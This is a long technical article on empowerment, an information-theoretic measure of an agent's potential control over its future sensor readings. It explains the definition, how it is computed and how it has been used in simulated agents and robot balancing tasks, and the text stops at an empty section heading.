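# Empowerment as intrinsic motivation in artificial agents and animals, and as a utility function

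## Intrinsic motivation and the idea of keeping options open

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure, in bits, of how much an agent's actions could influence what it later senses or the later state of its world. An agent whose actions make no difference that it can notice has an empowerment of zero. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the measure in 2005 as a utility function for animals and machines that have no particular task. Work on it now spans robotics, machine learning, biology and psychology.

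*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of the first years of this work, explains the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no wine bottle at hand. They don't reach this preference by comparing their chances of survival over a whole life with and without the corkscrew. Most people would also rather be rich than poor, healthy than sick, and free than imprisoned. Salge and colleagues think people prefer these states because they are better prepared in them, meaning they could do more, whatever turns out to need doing. Empowerment is an attempt to measure this preparedness.

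Empowerment measures how much an agent could influence what it later senses, whether or not it ever uses that influence. Counting the agent's possible actions is not enough, because different actions can have the same effect. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) describes an agent with a hundred different actions that all lead to the same perceived result. That agent has no control over anything. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two states, and can tell them apart, is better off.

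### Agents, policies and rewards

Most research on empowerment uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error. An agent here is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a bacterium, a person, a robot or a character in a computer game.

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) describes a small simulated world that can illustrate the other terms. The agent's state is the grid cell it occupies and which of four directions it faces. Its three actions are stepping forward, turning left and turning right. Walls block it, a step on ice may take it somewhere unintended, and lava ends the run. Its sensor readings are the information it receives about this world. In one version, it sees only the part of the grid around it, so its sensor reading contains less information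 than the full state.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state. A reward is a number it receives after a step, and the agent learns by changing its policy to increase its total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies their value by a discount factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its value, and with 0.99 about 90 per cent, so a factor near 1 makes the agent patient. A utility function is more general than a reward. It is any rule that scores situations by how much an agent should prefer them.

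In most applications, a designer with a task in mind sets the reward, such as a point for reaching the exit of a maze. This reward is extrinsic. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) starts from the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's definition of intrinsic motivation as doing something for the satisfaction of doing it and not for some separate result. For a machine, an intrinsic motivation is a drive that the agent computes from its own interaction with its world, without a task reward. The two kinds can be combined, and in the usual formal treatment, which *Causality in the human niche* (2025) summarises, the agent maximises their sum.

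Intrinsic motivation can still be connected with survival. Salge and colleagues use biology's distinction between the ultimate cause of a behaviour, which is always reproductive fitness, and its proximate cause, the mechanism operating in the animal at the time. Curiosity is a proximate cause, and evolution can favour it because it improves fitness on average, even though it will get some animals killed. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv were looking for another mechanism of this sort.

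### What the 2005 papers set out to solve

In *Empowerment*, the other 2005 paper, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv start from the observation that designers of adaptive systems write a utility function for a particular system and task, tune it, and then have to begin again when either changes. For example, a function that scores a walking robot by the distance it covers is useless for a robot arm.

Living things appear to manage without a designer who does this for them. The standard explanation is that evolution has biased each species towards some behaviours and away from others, but Klyubin and colleagues doubted that evolution could shape every behaviour separately. The signal available to it is largely death, which comes once in a lifetime and doesn't show which of an animal's many choices was the bad one. Populations are also finite and often small, while the number of possible behaviours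 is enormous. Klyubin and colleagues proposed that organisms have a further utility function that gives feedback during life. This would make the "fitness landscape" smoother, meaning that small improvements in behaviour would show up as small improvements in score. A measure of options might do this because an animal that wanders into a dead end loses options well before it dies.

The argument supports the existence of some intermediate signal, but it does not by itself show that the signal is empowerment, since pain and hunger also give feedback before death. The survey by Salge and colleagues lists three properties that were meant to set empowerment apart.

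The function should be *local*, meaning that an agent should be able to compute it from knowledge of how its surroundings respond to its actions, without a complete picture of the world or an endless record of the past. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) also adds a temporal sense of the word. The function looks only a limited number of steps ahead, so it can give quick feedback about the present state.

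The measure should be *universal*, so that one definition applies to any body in any environment. If an animal loses a leg, or its descendants evolve a new sense organ, we should still be able to compute the same quantity and compare its values before and after the change. This is why the measure uses information theory, which doesn't depend on what the actions and sensor readings mean.

It should also be *task-independent*, with no goal state or external reward in its definition. The 2005 papers treat this as part of universality, while the survey lists it separately but adds that some minor parameters may depend on the agent's niche.

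Someone still has to decide which actions and sensor readings enter the empowerment calculation, and over how many steps. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to seek empowerment in a version of Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and measured only the agent's influence over its inventory. Had they included health and hunger, an agent could have gained empowerment from being able to lower its own health at will. The designer's judgement, which empowerment as proposed in 2005 was meant to remove from the utility function, can therefore return through the choice of what counts as an outcome, though there is less of it than in a reward written for a task.

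### Homeostasis, affordances and mobility

The 2005 papers take up several older ideas, and each left a mark on the definition.

Homeostasis is the oldest of these ideas. The empowerment papers cite the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby for the view that organisms keep certain "essential variables", such as body temperature or blood sugar, within bounds. This gives an animal a local signal about which way to act. Klyubin and colleagues objected that only the mechanism is general. The variables, and the means of regulating each, had to evolve separately in different groups of organisms, so the problem of case-by-case design remains.

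The empowerment papers adopt the psychologist James Gibson's principle that an animal perceives its surroundings in terms of what it can do there, not as geometry. Gibson called these possibilities affordances. For example, a stair affords climbing to a creature with legs of the right length. The papers conclude that only differences the agent can sense count as differences in what it has done. Turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right are the same act if the agent senses only which page lies open at the end, but different acts if it also feels the moving hand. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives any effect of it, directly or indirectly, that ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can observe the firing.

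The idea of counting options came from board games. Play in Othello, also known as Reversi, improved markedly once people discovered mobility, the number of moves open to a player in a given position. Other things being equal, the player with more moves has the advantage. Klyubin and colleagues saw the same pattern in goods as different as sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person, all of which give their owner more options. These examples are weak evidence because Klyubin and colleagues chose them to fit the pattern. The pattern was still a useful guide to a definition, partly because the shortcomings of plain mobility show what a measure of control needs. Two moves may have the same result, and outside board games one move may have different results on different occasions. A measure of control therefore has to count moves with the same result as one and give less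 weight to moves with unpredictable results. Channel capacity, the quantity from communication theory that defines empowerment, does both.

Psychologists had independently reached similar ideas, as Salge and colleagues point out in their 2014 paper. Rainer Oesterreich argued that people should act so that different actions lead to perceivably different outcomes, and coined the term *Effizienzdivergenz*, or efficiency divergence, for this property. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster's maxim was to always act so as to increase the number of choices. Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness suggests that people learn to avoid situations in which their actions have random effects or none, and that being stuck in one can damage their mental health. Oesterreich's idea is the closest to empowerment, lacking only a way to calculate how far the outcomes diverge.

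### How empowerment differs from curiosity

Curiosity, the best-known intrinsic motivation in machine learning, is easy to mistake for empowerment because both can keep an agent busy without a task. Mantiuk and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who has two new toys. One lights up whenever the child presses its button, while the other flickers at random, whatever the child does. Both toys are novel at first, but the child can control only the one with the button, and keeps that control even after there is nothing left to learn about it.

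*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes three main ways to formalize curiosity. Surprisal rewards an agent for observations that its model of the world predicted badly. Learning progress rewards it for how much a new observation improves the model. Bayesian information gain rewards it for the information it gains about how the environment works. Surprisal has a well-known flaw called the "noisy TV" problem. An agent rewarded for surprisal will keep watching a screen full of static, because static is always surprising even when there is nothing to learn from it.

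Researchers often cite the noisy television as a reason to prefer empowerment to curiosity, because static gives no empowerment when no action changes it predictably. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) goes too far in describing the noisy television as a classic failure of systems that seek information gain. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that the expected surprisal reward equals the true information gain plus a term for pure noise, and the noise term is what keeps the agent watching. True information gain runs out when there is nothing left to learn, but it can rarely be computed exactly, and the estimates used in its place can go wrong.

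More fundamentally, a curiosity reward depends on the agent's history, since the same observation is worth less the second time. Empowerment depends only on the agent's current state and what it could do from there. Salge and colleagues phrase the question as "what would be a good state to be in?" An agent that knows its world perfectly gets no further reward from curiosity, but it can still prefer a crossroads to a dead end because the crossroads gives it more options.

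Mantiuk and colleagues tested agents with different drives in the grid world with ice and lava, for 10,000 steps at a time. The agent that sought information gain discovered the most states, but it kept returning to the ice to try to predict its unpredictable effects, and often slid into the lava. The agent that sought empowerment never died, but it stayed in its starting state. This is probably because it had to estimate empowerment from its own model of the grid. At the outset, that model predicts the same spread of results for every action in an untried cell, so the agent expects to have no control there. It also looked only one step ahead, so the result may not hold for agents that look further. An agent that added the rewards for information gain and empowerment explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it had recognised it as uncontrollable.

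A thought experiment in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) makes the same point without depending on how well an agent learns. A machine has an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display dead. Play keeps the display working, so that the agent's buttons determine which of two digits appears, in a random colour, but does not reveal whether the alarm will ring. The agent already knows how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from it. Even so, every policy that maximises empowerment chooses play, because choosing a digit gives one bit of empowerment each time the display responds and the dead display gives none. A surprisal reward also leads the agent to choose play,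 because the random colours remain surprising.

Salge and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that they did not design empowerment for exploration. It ranks states once the agent knows how its surroundings respond, and they call it a complement to curiosity rather than a rival. This limits what one can expect of an agent whose only drive is empowerment, because somebody, or some other drive, has to supply that knowledge.

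### Three uses of the measure

Researchers have proposed three uses for empowerment, and each needs its own kind of evidence. The first is as a drive for machines. The claim is that if an agent with no task seeks empowerment, its behavior will help with many tasks it might later receive. Salge and colleagues note an exception, which is that an empowerment-seeking agent will not go to the state a user wants if that state has few options.

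The second use of empowerment is in a hypothesis about organisms, which holds that evolution has produced creatures that behave as if they were maximising their empowerment when they have no specific goal. The hypothesis leaves open whether any animal actually computes empowerment. Salge and colleagues wrote in 2013 that no existing work had settled either this hypothesis or the claim about machines.

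The third use of empowerment is as a core utility, the thing an agent ultimately wants. Klyubin and colleagues summed up their proposal as "everything else being equal, keep your options open", which makes empowerment a way of choosing when nothing else decides the matter. Jacob Cannell removed that condition in 2022 when he proposed that an agent's own empowerment could be the core utility of a selfish AI, and the empowerment of others that of an altruistic one.

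## How empowerment is defined and calculated

All three uses depend on the same calculation, which Klyubin and colleagues borrowed from communication theory. In that theory, a sender transmits a signal through a channel, and a receiver gets a version that noise may have changed. In the empowerment calculation, the agent is both sender and receiver, and the world is the channel. The agent sends a signal by acting and receives it as a later sensor reading. Empowerment is the most information the agent could send itself this way.

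### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a quantity X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all values of x. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.469 bits, because one can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who already knows X. Mutual information is the difference that this knowledge makes:

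I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Suppose a person has two buttons, one that turns a lamp green and one that turns it red, and presses them equally often. An onlooker who can't see the buttons has one bit of uncertainty about the lamp's colour. Knowing which button the person pressed removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between button and colour is one bit. If the buttons are disconnected and the colour is random, knowing the button doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and the mutual information is zero.

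Mutual information also depends on the person's habits. Someone who only ever presses the first button only ever sees green. The colour then has no entropy, so the mutual information is zero even though both buttons work. Channel capacity removes this dependence:

C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

Here p(x) is the probability that the sender uses signal x, and the capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of these probabilities can give. For the two working buttons, the capacity is one bit, regardless of which button the person usually presses.

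### The channel from actions to sensor readings

Salge and colleagues describe an agent and its world with a causal Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. At each time step t, the diagram has a sensor reading S, an action A and a variable R for the state of everything else. In this perception-action loop, R determines S, S influences A, and A and R together produce the next R. An agent with memory needs a fourth variable, which carries information from earlier steps.

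To calculate empowerment, we have to remove the sensor reading's influence on the action. Otherwise the agent may appear to control things that it only reacts to. For example, a person who takes an umbrella whenever the sky is dark will find that carrying it coincides with rain. If the person decided by tossing a coin, the correlation would disappear. Salge and colleagues therefore use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notion of causation, which concerns how the world responds when someone sets the action from outside. In a simulation, a programmer can try every action from the same state. With recorded data, one has to rule out common causes of the action and the outcome, and any influence of the outcome on the action.

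The empowerment of a state s is then

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

where A is the agent's action and S′ is the outcome, either a later sensor reading or a later state of the world. For n-step empowerment, A stands for a whole sequence of n actions, and S′ for the outcome after the last of them. Written out in full, the mutual information is

I(A; S′ | s) = Σ p(a) p(s′|a, s) log₂ [ p(s′|a, s) / p(s′|s) ]

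The sum runs over all actions and outcomes. p(s′|a, s) is the probability of an outcome after a particular action, and p(s′|s) is that outcome's overall probability when the agent picks its actions with the probabilities p(a). An action adds a lot to the total if it makes an otherwise rare outcome likely.

### Potential influence and actual behaviour

The formula takes a maximum, so empowerment measures what an agent could do. In their 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues suggest imagining the agent without its controller and studying the "empty shell" of a body that remains.

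The action probabilities that achieve the maximum are only a means of scoring a state, not the agent's policy. The 2005 papers describe them as the probabilities an agent should follow to get the most information into its sensors, but an agent that seeks empowerment has no reason to do that. It calculates the empowerment of the states that each action may lead to, and takes the action with the highest average. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024), a primer on utility measures of this kind, uses this decision rule. For example, at a junction where one of four passages is a dead end, the maximising probabilities for one-step empowerment give the dead end the same weight as the other passages, because stepping into it is one more distinguishable outcome. The agent would still avoid the dead end.

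Effective empowerment leaves out the maximum and measures the information that an agent's current policy sends. In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) calculated it for many policies in a world with two states and two actions. In the first state, the agent has no control over what happens next. In the second, one action keeps the agent there and the other moves it to the first. Taken by itself, the second state has an empowerment of one bit, which the agent would reach by choosing the two actions equally often. The policy that sends the most information in the long run stays in the second state with probability two thirds, because each time the agent leaves, it spends time in the first state, where it has no control.

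A helmsman who follows fixed rules has no effective empowerment, even though he steers the ship. Anyone who knows the rules and what he has seen can already predict his every move, so his actions add no information. Similarly, in Lucas and Precup's small world, a policy that always takes the same action in the same state scores zero bits. Effective empowerment is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent changes the world, and most work on empowerment uses the potential version.

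### Counting outcomes in a deterministic world

If every action has exactly one outcome, knowing the action is enough to know the outcome, so H(S′|A) is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the outcome. That entropy is largest when all N reachable outcomes are equally likely, and it is then log₂ N. Empowerment in a deterministic world is therefore the logarithm of the number of outcomes that the agent can reach and tell apart.

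Klyubin and colleagues' first example in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* is an endless square grid. At each step, the agent can move to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay where it is, and its sensor reports its position. Apart from the starting cell, there are 4 cells exactly one step away, 8 cells two steps away, and in general 4k cells k steps away. Within n steps the agent can therefore reach

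1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + n) = 2n² + 2n + 1

cells. This is 5 cells for one step, which gives log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, and 61 cells for five steps, which gives log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits.

The two-step case shows why the maximum is needed even here. The agent has 25 sequences of two actions but only 13 cells to reach. Five sequences end where they began, while only one leads to each of the four furthest cells. If the agent picked all 25 sequences equally often, it would end up in some cells more often than others, and the mutual information would be 3.54 bits. To reach the maximum of log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits, it has to favour the sequences that lead to rarely visited cells.

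Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid and calculated five-step empowerment for every cell around it. A box that the agent cannot move lowers empowerment nearby, from 5.93 bits to as little as 5.86, because an agent right next to the box can reach only 58 cells instead of 61. It loses the cell under the box, and also the two furthest cells in the line behind it, because walking round the box takes two extra steps. The result is the same whether or not the agent's sensor reports where the box is, since the box never moves.

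If the agent can push the box, its empowerment depends on what it senses. When the sensor reports only the agent's own position, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without a box. When the sensor also reports the box's position, empowerment rises as the agent gets closer to the box, up to 7.79 bits, because two routes to the same cell count as different outcomes if they leave the box in different places. The maximum of 7.79 bits corresponds to about 221 combinations of agent and box positions. On the empty grid, the agent would need ten steps instead of five to have as many outcomes.

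The same formula gave a lower value near the fixed box and a higher one near the movable box, without anyone specifying that movable objects are interesting. But the preference for the movable box depends entirely on the sensor, which Klyubin and colleagues chose. The example doesn't yet need information theory, because all these numbers can be found by counting configurations.

Klyubin and colleagues' second experiment used a ten-by-ten maze. One-step empowerment ranged from 1 bit in a dead end, where the agent can only stay or go back, to 2.32 bits in a cell without walls. Ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, corresponding to about 23 to 85 reachable cells. It tended to be lower in cells whose shortest paths to all the other cells were longer on average.

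Salge and colleagues find this interesting because empowerment depends only on what lies within the horizon, while average distance is a property of the whole maze. An agent might therefore learn something about its wider world from its immediate surroundings. However, an agent can reach up to 85 of the 100 cells in ten steps, so the maze tests that idea only weakly. Salge and colleagues also describe a 2008 study in which Anthony and colleagues found a similar relation in a box-pushing world and in random networks. The relation did not hold when the box was beyond the agent's horizon, and by 2013 nobody had worked out in which worlds it holds.

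Empowerment and average distance can also diverge when there is danger. If a predator roams the maze, a central cell may be a bad place, but the average distance doesn't reflect this. Klyubin and colleagues propose treating death as a state in which all actions have the same effect. Its empowerment is then zero, and action sequences that end in death no longer count as separate options.

### Actions with uncertain results

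When actions can fail, channel capacity reflects how reliable they are as well as how many outcomes the agent can reach. Take an agent with two actions and two possible outcomes, where each action produces its own outcome with probability 0.9 and the other outcome with probability 0.1. By symmetry, the mutual information is highest when the agent chooses the actions equally often, which makes the outcomes equally likely and gives H(S′) = 1 bit. Once we know the action, the remaining uncertainty about the outcome is 0.469 bits, the same as for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The empowerment is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, compared with 1 bit if the actions never failed.

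Suppose the agent gets a third action, which produces each outcome with probability 0.5. The number of available actions rises from two to three, but empowerment stays at 0.531 bits. The third action gives no information about the outcome, so choosing it some of the time lowers the mutual information between actions and outcomes. If the agent used all three actions equally often, the mutual information would be only 0.354 bits.

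A few reliable actions can therefore give an agent more empowerment than a larger number of unreliable ones. An agent with four actions, each of which produces its own outcome 70 per cent of the time and each of the other three outcomes 10 per cent of the time, has an empowerment of 0.643 bits. An agent with two actions, each of which always produces its own distinct outcome, has an empowerment of 1 bit.

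Fractions of a bit are harder to interpret than a count of outcomes. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) points out that, strictly speaking, channel capacity describes what a sender can achieve over many uses of the channel. At 0.531 bits per use, a sender could transmit nearly 531 bits in a thousand uses, with very few errors, by spreading each message over many signals. An animal at a cliff edge can't do this because it gets only one attempt. In a noisy world, empowerment is therefore a reasonable measure of how distinguishable the agent's options are, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent can bring about any particular outcome.

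### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

In the example with two noisy actions, symmetry gave us the best probabilities. In general one has to search for them, and the standard method is an algorithm that Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published independently in 1972. It begins with some probability for each action, usually the same for all, and repeats two steps:

1. For each action a, calculate how far its outcomes differ from the overall mixture of outcomes: d(a) = Σ p(s′|a, s) log₂ [ p(s′|a, s) / p(s′|s) ].
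2. Multiply the probability of each action by 2 to the power d(a), then divide all the results by their sum, so that they add up to one again.

The two noisy actions and the random one each start with probability 1/3, and the overall mixture makes both outcomes equally likely. The noisy actions each have d = 0.531. The random action has d = 0 because its outcomes have the same probabilities as the mixture. Since 2 to the power 0.531 is 1.445, the new probabilities are in the proportions 1.445 to 1.445 to 1. Dividing by their sum gives about 0.37, 0.37 and 0.26.

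This update raises the mutual information from 0.354 to 0.394 bits. Each further update reduces the random action's probability relative to the others by the same factor, and after ten updates its probability is about 1 per cent. The probabilities converge to 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the mutual information converges to 0.531 bits, which is the empowerment. In practice, one stops when the estimate hardly changes between updates.

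Every action needs a nonzero initial probability, because each update multiplies the previous probability and so leaves a zero at zero. The logarithm and the exponential must also have the same base. Salge and colleagues state that they use base-2 logarithms but print the update with the natural exponential function, which requires natural logarithms.

### Which outcomes count

The definition leaves open several choices that can change which states an agent prefers. One, illustrated by the box experiment, is what goes into S′. The 2005 papers use the sensor reading after the last action, while many later papers use the state of the world. The two versions give the same result if the agent can sense the full state. If it can't, the sensor version leaves out effects that the agent will never notice, and it may let an agent gain empowerment by changing its sensors instead of its situation.

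Klyubin and colleagues also allow S′ to be a series of sensor readings, or the agent's memory. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the entire sequence of states the agent passes through, which gives a value at least as high as using the final state alone. On the open grid, five steps lead to 61 final cells but 3,125 different paths, so counting paths instead of final cells raises empowerment from 5.93 to 11.61 bits. An agent scored by its paths may value a place where it can take many distinguishable paths, even if they all end in the same few cells.

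More detailed sensing can make empowerment useless for choosing between states. If an agent's sensor reading includes a record of every action it has taken, each action sequence leads to a different reading, whatever state the agent starts in. Every state then has the same empowerment.

When several agents share a world, the behavior of the others is part of each agent's channel. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate a person's empowerment in the presence of a robot by averaging over the robot's possible actions under its policy. The person's empowerment in a given state can therefore change when only the robot's policy changes.

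### How far ahead to look

With a horizon of one step, an agent in a tiny room whose walls are just out of reach has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field. With a longer horizon, walls and objects within reach also affect empowerment. For the agent on the grid, five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits at every cell more than five steps from the box, and changes only when the agent can reach the box within five steps.

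A horizon can also be too long. With a horizon of 100 steps, an agent in the ten-by-ten maze can reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits everywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after the gods of the Trojan War, who could do anything meaningful only through human fighters with limited knowledge and power. The horizon has to suit the size of the world and the speed at which the agent moves through it. Salge and colleagues left open how to choose it, so the claim that one definition serves every agent without adjustment needs qualification.

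### What the agent knows about its situation

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the state it starts from. Suppose instead that it doesn't know how a light switch is wired. In half of all houses, pushing the switch up turns the light on, and in the other half it turns the light off. Averaged over the houses, the light is on half the time whether the switch is up or down. An agent that cannot tell the houses apart therefore has zero empowerment, while an agent that knows the wiring has one bit.

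Salge and colleagues call the first quantity context-free empowerment and the second state-dependent empowerment. In between lies contextual empowerment, for an agent with partial knowledge. If each switch has a label that describes the wiring correctly nine times in ten, an agent that reads it is in the position of our agent with two noisy actions, and has 0.531 bits. More knowledge of the context never lowers the average:

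context-free ≤ contextual ≤ state-dependent

Klyubin and colleagues (2008) suggest that an agent could use this to decide what to remember. It would look for the most compact summary of its past that raises its empowerment above the context-free value. In the example, one bit about the wiring is enough, and the colour of the house doesn't matter. An agent can make this comparison itself, because both values depend only on its actions and sensor readings. However, researchers often calculate empowerment in published examples from the true state of the simulated world, which a real animal would not know.

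### Open-loop and closed-loop empowerment

The 2005 definition is open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes all n actions in advance and carries them out without using new observations. Real agents observe as they act, and closed-loop empowerment lets later actions depend on what the agent has observed so far.

Feedback can increase an agent's empowerment. For example, suppose an agent's first step lands it at random in one of two rooms, each with a lamp and four buttons, and its sensor reports the room and the state of the lamp. In the left room, button 1 turns the lamp on, button 2 turns it off, and buttons 3 and 4 set it at random. In the right room, button 3 turns the lamp on, button 4 turns it off, and buttons 1 and 2 set it at random. If the agent can see which room it is in before choosing a button, it can use the two that work, and it has one bit of empowerment. If it must choose before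 taking that first step, its button will work only half the time, and it has half a bit.

Once actions respond to observations, mutual information no longer measures the agent's influence alone. Suppose a light flashes red or green at random ten times, and after each flash the agent presses a disconnected button of the same colour. Its actions match the light closely, but all the influence runs from the light to the agent. The information theorist James Massey's directed information, which he introduced in 1990, separates the two directions. For actions A₁ to Aₙ and the observations O₁ to Oₙ that follow them, it is

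I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the steps i from 1 to n. At each step, it counts only what the actions so far reveal about the next observation beyond what the earlier observations already reveal. For the agent with the disconnected buttons it is zero. Capdepuy (2011), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, used directed information to extend empowerment to agents with feedback, as Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) recount in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. Closed-loop empowerment is the largest directed information that any policy achieves, including policies that respond to observations.

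Abel and colleagues extend the measure further, to any stretch of actions and any stretch of observations. The 2005 definition uses only the last observation, while Capdepuy's sum includes every observation along the way. An agent that acts blindly for two steps on the open grid therefore has 3.70 bits of empowerment over the final cell but 4.64 bits over the whole path. Because of this difference, Abel and colleagues are not quite right to present the 2005 definition as the special case in which the agent ignores what it observes.

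In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected feedback to change little in most scenarios and to make the calculation much harder. Feedback adds nothing in a deterministic world that the agent knows, because the agent can already predict every observation. The two-room example suggests that feedback matters most where chance determines which actions will work. An animal's world is often like that, so open-loop values probably understate what an animal could do.

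### The cost of looking ahead

The most serious practical obstacle to calculating empowerment is the number of action sequences. With five actions there are 5ⁿ sequences of length n, which is 3,125 for five steps, about 9.8 million for ten, and about 95 trillion for twenty. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs the probability of every outcome for each sequence, and it goes through all of them again in each round. To compare several states, an agent must repeat the whole calculation for each one.

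In a deterministic grid, one can find the cells reachable in one step and then extend that set step by step, so a five-step calculation deals with 61 cells instead of 3,125 action sequences. This method does not work with noise, because two sequences that can end in the same cells may do so with different probabilities.

Salge and colleagues describe an approximation called impoverished empowerment, which Anthony and colleagues published in 2011. It examines all action sequences of a manageable length, keeps the few that contribute most to empowerment, and continues from where those end. Without noise, two sequences that end in neighbouring cells count as much as two that end far apart. Adding a little noise improves the selection because the outcomes of neighbouring sequences then overlap, so the method favours a wider spread. The method still requires a list of discrete actions and a model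 of their effects. Robots with continuous movements need other approximations, and agents without a model have to learn to estimate their empowerment from experience.

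## Controlling simulated bodies and robots by empowerment

The position and speed of a pendulum or a bicycle can take any value in a range. If its motion is perfectly predictable, two slightly different pushes lead to two different states. Every state would then have the highest possible empowerment, so empowerment could not be used to distinguish good states from bad ones. Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, avoided this by adding a little random noise to the predicted outcomes. Two pushes then count as fully separate options only if their results don't overlap once the noise is added. The noise can represent the limited precision of a robot's sensors or motors.

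### Estimating empowerment by sampling

Jung and colleagues gave the agent a short list of actions, such as five levels of motor force, and listed every sequence of three or five of them. For each sequence, a model of the body's dynamics predicted a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of outcomes. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm requires a measure of how much each sequence's distribution differs from the mixture of all of them, which for continuous outcomes is an integral with no simple solution. They therefore estimated it by drawing 200 random outcomes for each sequence, dividing each outcome's probability density under that sequence by its density under the mixture, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios.

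The computation grows with the square of the number of action sequences, because every sampled outcome must be checked against every sequence. Three steps with five possible actions give 125 sequences, so estimating empowerment for a single state takes about three million checks. In the harder tasks, Jung and colleagues held each action for several simulation steps to look further ahead without adding sequences.

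At every step, the controller takes the action that leads to the state with the highest estimated empowerment, then observes the body's actual state and repeats. It compares only the states it could reach next and never plans a route to a distant state of high empowerment.

### Three balancing tasks without a reward

The first task was a pendulum that starts at rest, hanging down from a motor. The motor provides at most 5 newton metres of torque, while gravity exerts a torque of 9.81 when the pendulum is horizontal, so the motor cannot lift it directly and has to swing it back and forth to build up energy. The controller swung the pendulum to the top this way and kept it balanced there, although it looked only three steps of 0.2 seconds ahead. Jung and colleagues also computed the best possible behaviour for an agent with the explicit goal of reaching the top quickly and staying there, and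 the resulting trajectory was nearly the same.

In the second task, a bicycle moves at a constant 10 kilometres an hour, and the rider can shift sideways or turn the handlebars. The bicycle counts as fallen when it leans by more than 12 degrees. After that, no action has any effect, so empowerment is zero. Jung and colleagues started the bicycle at many combinations of lean and sideways speed, and the controller kept it upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of them. In many of the failures, no controller could have prevented the fall. One failure was due to estimation error. Starting upright, the bicycle recovered from a roll of 20 degrees per second to one side, but it recovered from the same roll to the other side only after Jung and colleagues increased the number of samples.

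The third body, the acrobot, resembles a gymnast hanging from a high bar who can only bend at the hips. The empowerment controller swung it up into a handstand and balanced it there. The two basic actions, full force in either direction, are too crude for balancing, so Jung and colleagues added a third action, a conventional controller designed for the handstand. That action works only very close to the handstand, so it cannot swing the acrobot up. Empowerment therefore accounts for the swing-up and for the choice of when to use the third action, but much of the balancing came from designers who knew the goal.

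None of these experiments uses a reward, but Jung and colleagues did adjust the settings. They found a sufficient horizon for each body informally and chose the amount of noise by trial and error. With too little noise, nearly all outcomes count as distinct, and with too much, the agent can't tell its actions apart. They acknowledge that all three are survival tasks, in which the body must stay within a narrow stable region or lose control.

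### Why an upright pendulum has high empowerment

The agent has the most control when the pendulum is upright and about to fall, because gravity amplifies the agent's pushes there. If the agent nudges the pendulum slightly to the left, gravity pulls it further left, and the same happens on the right. Small differences in the agent's pushes therefore become large differences in where the pendulum ends up. At the bottom, gravity pulls the pendulum back to the centre and cancels part of every push.

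A small constant push moves a frictionless one-metre pendulum about 1.8 times as far from the upright position as from the hanging one in 0.6 seconds, and about five times as far in one second. An agent at the top can therefore choose between more distinguishable futures, as long as it keeps correcting small errors to stay there. But if the pendulum is already falling fast, a weak motor can do little to change where it goes.

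Control engineers call the upright position an unstable equilibrium. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu et al., 2021) describes the tendency of empowerment-seeking agents to end up at unstable equilibria as the essential property of empowerment, and uses it to test the quality of empowerment estimates. Standing and walking also involve staying near an unstable equilibrium, so researchers have tried using empowerment to control legged bodies.

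### Learning the dynamics while acting

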